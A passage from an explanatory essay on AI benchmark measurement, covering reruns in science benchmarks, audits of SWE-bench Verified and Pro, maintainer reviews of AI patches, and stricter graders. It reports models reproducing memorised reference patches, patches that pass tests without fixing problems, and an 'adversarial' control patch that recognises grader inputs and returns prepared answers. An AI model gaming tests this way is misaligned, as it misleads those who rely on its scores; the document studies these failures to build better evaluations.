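A rerun can also do worse than the published result. CarbonGlobe, a forecasting benchmark, used the test data to choose its final model. When Zhong and colleagues chose the model without the test data, and trained it on 10% less data, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. An agent following this fairer procedure would start with an error almost 6% higher than the published one.

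*NatureBench* has some protection against such mismatches. Its researchers ran the original authors' released outputs through the scoring program where they could, and compared the results with the published scores. Running the original authors' full method under the benchmark's conditions is a stronger check, because it also covers differences in training.

### An engineering gain or a new method?

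*NatureBench* classified 900 runs by ten of the agents, of which 290 matched or beat the published result. In 45.5% of these successes, the agent recast the scientific problem as ordinary supervised prediction, training a general-purpose model on examples with known answers. Tuning, better data pipelines and larger or pretrained models accounted for another 37.2%. Only 8.3% came from a different approach based on reasoning about the science, and 9.0% came from a method similar to the published one.

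Supervised prediction may be common among the successes mainly because agents choose it so often (in 41.4% of all runs, by a separate classification), rather than because it works especially well. Agents matched the published result in 37.7% of runs where their method belonged to the same broad family as the paper's, compared with 29.6% of runs with other methods.

The winning changes in AGENT4SCI were similar. Agents adjusted learning rates, enlarged models and replaced one standard component with another, and they rarely used ideas specific to the scientific problem. Claude repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, a common way of reducing the size of a model's training steps, as a creative breakthrough.

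Code can still be good when its method isn't new. On the cancer-gene task, Opus 4.7 trained several versions of a standard type of neural network for connected data and averaged their predictions. Its gap rose from −0.017 to 0.177 over six submissions. *NatureBench* calls this a genuine success but notes that the agent did not propose a new method. A biologist who wants the most accurate list of candidate genes doesn't need the method to be new.

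However, the biologist may also need to know why a model selected a gene, and the original paper's title refers to "interpretable identification". The score measures only how well the model ranks genes, so it doesn't show whether the agent's average of several networks is an improvement for this purpose. *NatureBench* acknowledges that an agent may get a large lead by pursuing one metric when the original authors had balanced several aims.

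*NatureBench* presents its contest as one of discovery, and the lack of new ideas counts against that claim. But many of the published papers would also fail a strict test of invention. According to *NatureBench*, most of them adapted established methods to a new scientific setting. An agent that does the same has done a comparable piece of work, although the researchers also had to find the problem and show why it mattered.

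AGENT4SCI also makes it harder to credit a win to the agent's method. Opus 4.6 improved published models by a median of 5.6%, and by more than 10% on a quarter of the benchmarks, mostly through routine engineering. So when an agent's different method beats a published result by 5% or even 10%, the published method might have done just as well with more tuning. Finding out which method is better would require giving both the same computing power and tuning effort, then comparing them on new test data.

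Engineering and insight can be hard to tell apart. PFDelta, an AGENT4SCI benchmark, involves predicting the state of an electricity grid. Its metric is the *power-balance loss*, which measures how far a prediction violates the physical requirement that power flows balance. Opus 4.6 reduced this loss by 64.4%, largely by adding a form of the metric to the prediction model's training objective and adjusting the training settings.

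Zhong and colleagues then gave the agent three short sets of instructions to look for bolder ideas, use its processors efficiently and question its own progress every hour. With these instructions, Opus recognised that the power-balance loss follows from physical laws, so a model can learn from it without examples of correct answers. It made the loss the main training objective and used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the grid's equations. The reduction rose to 91.0%.

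Across all 20 benchmarks, the instructions raised Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1%, and the number of benchmarks with gains over 10% from five to nine. The researchers had written the instructions after studying agents' failures on the same benchmarks, so they may help less elsewhere. But the results suggest that agents produced few scientific ideas in the ordinary runs partly because of how the researchers had asked for them.

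The second PFDelta solution is the better candidate for a new method, because it uses the physics of the problem. It also optimises the metric more directly than the first. The metric doesn't count the time spent solving the equations, so an engineer who wanted a neural network because it is faster than an ordinary solver would have to time both solutions before choosing one.

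## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests made for an expert's patch?

A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch (add it to the project) by judging whether it solves the problem and fits the code around it. SWE-bench and its successors instead score a patch using the tests that came with an expert's patch. Code can pass those tests even if no maintainer would merge it. Correct code can also fail them because it differs from the expert's.

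### From a merged patch to a set of tests

In SWE-bench, an agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before an expert fixed it. The agent's patch must pass the hidden tests that failed before the expert's fix and passed after it. The patch must also pass regression tests, which check whether it broke anything else (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

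Developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions. Suppose a project wants the duplicate-removing function from the opening example to handle lists inside lists. The expert adds a helper called `search_list` and writes two tests, one for the helper and one that runs the whole function on a short list of lists. An agent that solves the problem without a helper fails, because the first test calls a function its version doesn't have. With only the second test, the plain-list version would pass, even though it would make the function far slower on long lists of numbers.

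Later benchmarks tried to remove unfair tasks or add harder ones. For SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public, but it also takes them from the history of real projects.

### Correct code that fails

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

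In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the expert's code that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, use the type labels in the code. The expert's patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the name isn't in the task description. A patch that handles the labels correctly still fails if its function has a different name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One expert's patch fixed three problems in a mathematics library, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

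The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and some of the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may be faulty too. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

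OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing that benchmark too. This time an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task.

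| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 249 (engineers) or 200 (agents and researcher) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 34.1% or 27.4% |

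OpenAI combined the two results for SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and some have descriptions that omit a requirement or contradict the tests. In one task, the agent must write out entries from a table of contents. The description shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description exactly fails.

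Other tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%.

The 30% estimate could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It is also hard to check. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

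### Memorised patches

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprising if so many tasks are broken. By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks have a main fault other than weak tests. If correct code always failed on those tasks, no model could score much above 75%, so models must have passed some of them. A model may produce what the tests require by following the project's conventions, or by reproducing the expert's patch from its training data.

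The expert's patch always passes the tests, so a model that reproduces it from memory passes too. Strict tests increase the advantage of memorisation because they reject other correct solutions but still accept the memorised one.

OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the recollection that Django, the web framework being patched, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

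OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced reference patches or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one patch after a prompt that gave little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers, an AI judge checked the strongest cases to see that it had not given too much away.

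These tests show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores. A model may recall a patch under persistent questioning without using it in an ordinary run. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference patch. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge signs of memorisation in footnotes to the scores they announced for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

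Where a model does reproduce the expert's patch, the score credits the generator with the expert's own work.

### Patches that pass but would not be merged

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, to find out what the benchmark's tests miss. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches from five models, covering 95 tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

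The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written each one. They could accept a patch or request changes. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks because the code was an old version, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

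About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human patches. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Code quality:** the patch was wordy or ignored the project's standards, for example.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch solved the problem but damaged another part of the project.
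- **Core functionality:** the patch did not solve the problem, or had bugs.

Rejections for core functionality show that some patches passed every test without fixing the problem properly, so the disagreement wasn't only about style.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 improved on 3.7 Sonnet mainly by producing patches with only quality problems where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models. A test score alone would not show which of these improvements a model had made.

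### The experts' own patches

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the experts' patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. These patches provide a human baseline for the AI results, since they all pass the tests by design. Because the maintainers requested changes to about a third of the patches their own projects had once merged, many of their objections to AI patches may also reflect strictness or chance.

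METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The difference between the share of tasks on which a model passed the tests and the share on which maintainers accepted its patch averaged 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. The two averages are enough to work out the rates behind them:

```
tests − maintainers          = 34.9
tests − maintainers / 0.68   = 24.2

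maintainers = 22.7,  tests = 57.6
```

| Share of tasks | Experts' patches | AI patches (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 100% | 57.6% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 68% | 22.7% |
| Accepted, relative to the experts | 100% | 33.4% |

The 24.2-point gap is the difference between the 57.6% of AI patches that passed the tests and the 33.4% acceptance rate after adjusting for the human baseline (22.7% divided by 68%). Maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests (22.7 out of 57.6), but they also accepted only 68% of the experts' patches. The AI patches that passed were therefore accepted a little under 60% as often as the experts'. Without the human baseline, a reader might conclude that the rejected 60% were bad.

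Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if every expert patch is good and the maintainers reject 32% of good patches but never accept a bad one. About 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests would then be good. If the maintainers instead accepted one bad patch in ten, the figure would be about 51%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If the baseline were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30. So the gap is real for these maintainers and models, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

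The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The experts' patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them were rated at least 80% ready. Many rejections of expert code were therefore about finishing touches, on which reviewers often disagree. But when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so finishing touches don't explain most of the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions.

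### How much work was left?

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, examined what was wrong with such patches and how long they would take to fix. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the experts' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches in full, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge.

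| Problem | Found in the four patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of their own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Other code-quality problems | 2 |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four patches ready to merge. The original developers averaged 1.3 hours per task across the whole set. A patch that isn't ready can therefore still save time, though these were rough guesses, and a maintainer would also have to find the faults.

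This study's main weakness is that the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers and judged the AI patches by comparing them with the experts'. They also did not review any expert patches the same way, so there is no equivalent of the 68%. But the results suggest that the later study was lenient in one respect. All four patches that passed the experts' tests had too few tests of their own, a flaw that METR told the maintainers to overlook in 2026.

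### Was the review fair to the agents?

The agents had one attempt each, whereas developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. So the maintainers were comparing first drafts with code that had, in most cases, already been through review. METR says that its results don't show a limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems. A fairer comparison would use the experts' first submissions, or let the agents revise their code in response to comments before the maintainers make a final decision.

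The maintainers may also have recognised some of the experts' patches, which were already part of the project. If this made them more likely to accept those patches, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24.2 points. A change in a project's standards would have the opposite effect, because an expert's patch could have met the standards of its time but fail today's. The maintainers may also have recognised AI-written code by its style or mistakes.

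Hiding the author matters because reviewers treat code differently when they know an AI system wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI system's change than a person's, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The survey measured what people said they would do, not how they judged real patches, but it suggests that AI-written code would be at a disadvantage if reviewers knew who wrote it.

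Reviewers also differ from one another, as experts do when they write code. METR reports an adjusted gap of 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could come from the project's standards or the reviewer's.

The maintainers saw several patches for the same problem, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign that the order of the patches affected their decisions.

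The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may write code that maintainers like better. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so this is weak evidence that the gap was growing. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may have been growing, shrinking or staying the same.

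The adjustment doesn't account for the other error, in which correct code fails the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed, and checked this on 31 such patches for 27 problems. The tests had wrongly failed a good patch for only one of the 27. Differences in sampling may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, while METR's small check covered three projects and was not a random sample. Even when a task's tests are faulty, an agent's patch can be wrong, and a maintainer would then reject it too.

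### Why ordinary merges don't settle the question

When an open-source project merges an agent's patch, that is weaker evidence that a maintainer judged the code acceptable than a deliberate verdict in a blind review, because many of these patches get little or no recorded attention from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

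A merge doesn't prove that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, by the researchers' criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show an improvement. Maintainers' verdicts, like test scores, measure only part of what makes code good, and timing the code is better evidence of a speedup than a merge is.

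Blind review by maintainers is still the most direct evidence of whether a patch fits a project, but it is slow and expensive because a maintainer has to read every patch from each new model. Benchmark builders have therefore looked for ways to write a maintainer's requirements into an automatic grader.

### Building a stricter grader

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task. They set conditions they would require before merging a patch, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero.

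The graders address several of the faults described above. When a test depends on a name like `get_annotation`, a language model can adapt the test to the name the agent chose. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which would catch the kind of empty test *Merged, Not Measured* found. Other checks limit how much of the project a patch may change. An AI judge also assesses some aspects of quality, though it has the usual weaknesses of such judges.

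In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A patch could fail even when the program's output was correct. For example, one task was to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Opus used the function for the first line of a longer warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the same place. If someone later changed where the function sends warnings, those lines would still go to the old place.

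Ordinary tests miss this kind of fault, but a careful maintainer might notice it. A stricter grader can also bring back the first error, though. If the condition had required one particular code layout, it would have failed correct alternatives, just as a narrow test does. A grader has to enforce the project's requirements without insisting on the expert's own solution.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by grading patches whose quality is already known. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 87 open-source projects, written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal who know the code well. The reference patches are new and unpublished, so a model can't have memorised them, although it has probably seen the projects. The benchmark accepts a task only if the reference patch gets full marks and both the unchanged code and a patch that only adds a comment get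 zero.

Nearly half of the tasks also include *control patches*, which test the grader itself. In the duplicates example, they might look like this:

| Control patch | Example | Required result | Tasks with this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Handles lists inside lists correctly, with a different design from the expert's | Pass | 35 |
| Lazy | Returns the original list unchanged | Low score | 42 |
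| Adversarial | Recognises the grader's lists and returns prepared answers | Fail | 30 |

The alternative patch guards against tests that reject correct code for differing from the expert's, and the other two guard against tests that pass bad code. SWE-bench has no equivalent safeguards, because its selection process runs the tests only on the old code and the expert's patch.

Tests that accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones are hard to write. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had AI systems write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on a large collection of correct and incorrect patches. The best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch in 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones in only 9.21% of tasks. Passing on a single reference patch is therefore weak evidence that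 a test will judge other people's code correctly.

### Conditions for merging

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, but some requirements count for more than their share of the points. *Blockers* are essential properties, and a patch that fails one can't score above a set limit. *Gates* are conditions that a maintainer would never trade for anything else, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. Failing a gate brings the score to zero:

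```
score = 0                          if the patch fails any gate
score = smaller of points and cap  if it fails a blocker
score = points                     otherwise
```

Suppose the duplicates task gives 50 points for handling lists inside lists, 20 for keeping the order and 30 for staying fast on long lists of numbers. The plain-list version earns 70 because it fails only on speed. If speed is a blocker that caps the score at 60, the version gets 60. If the task has a gate against editing the project's tests and the agent edited them, the score is zero.

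Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They earned full marks in 26.6% and 23.4% of runs, respectively. The researchers chose the tasks to be hard for current models, so these figures don't estimate how often the models succeed on ordinary work.

The conditions for merging account for only a small part of the lost points. Blockers lowered the score in 7.8% of all runs, and gates reduced it to zero in 2.3%. Without blockers and gates, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9 points higher. These differences are far smaller than the gap in METR's study, but they don't show that newer models have closed it. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates, and less than 1% of the benchmark's total points depend on AI judges assessing the sort of thing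 a reviewer looks for. Readability and fit with the project, which caused many of the rejections in METR's study, may therefore have little effect on these scores.

ExpertCrowd-SWE also has no equivalent of the 68%. The reference patch gets full marks because the benchmark requires it to, and the same engineer wrote both the patch and the grader. A second engineer given the same short request might lose points too, by choosing another design or overlooking an unstated project convention. Only 35 of the tasks have an alternative patch to show that the grader accepts a different design. Without other engineers' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether Opus 5.5's 67.3% is above or below what a typical expert would get.
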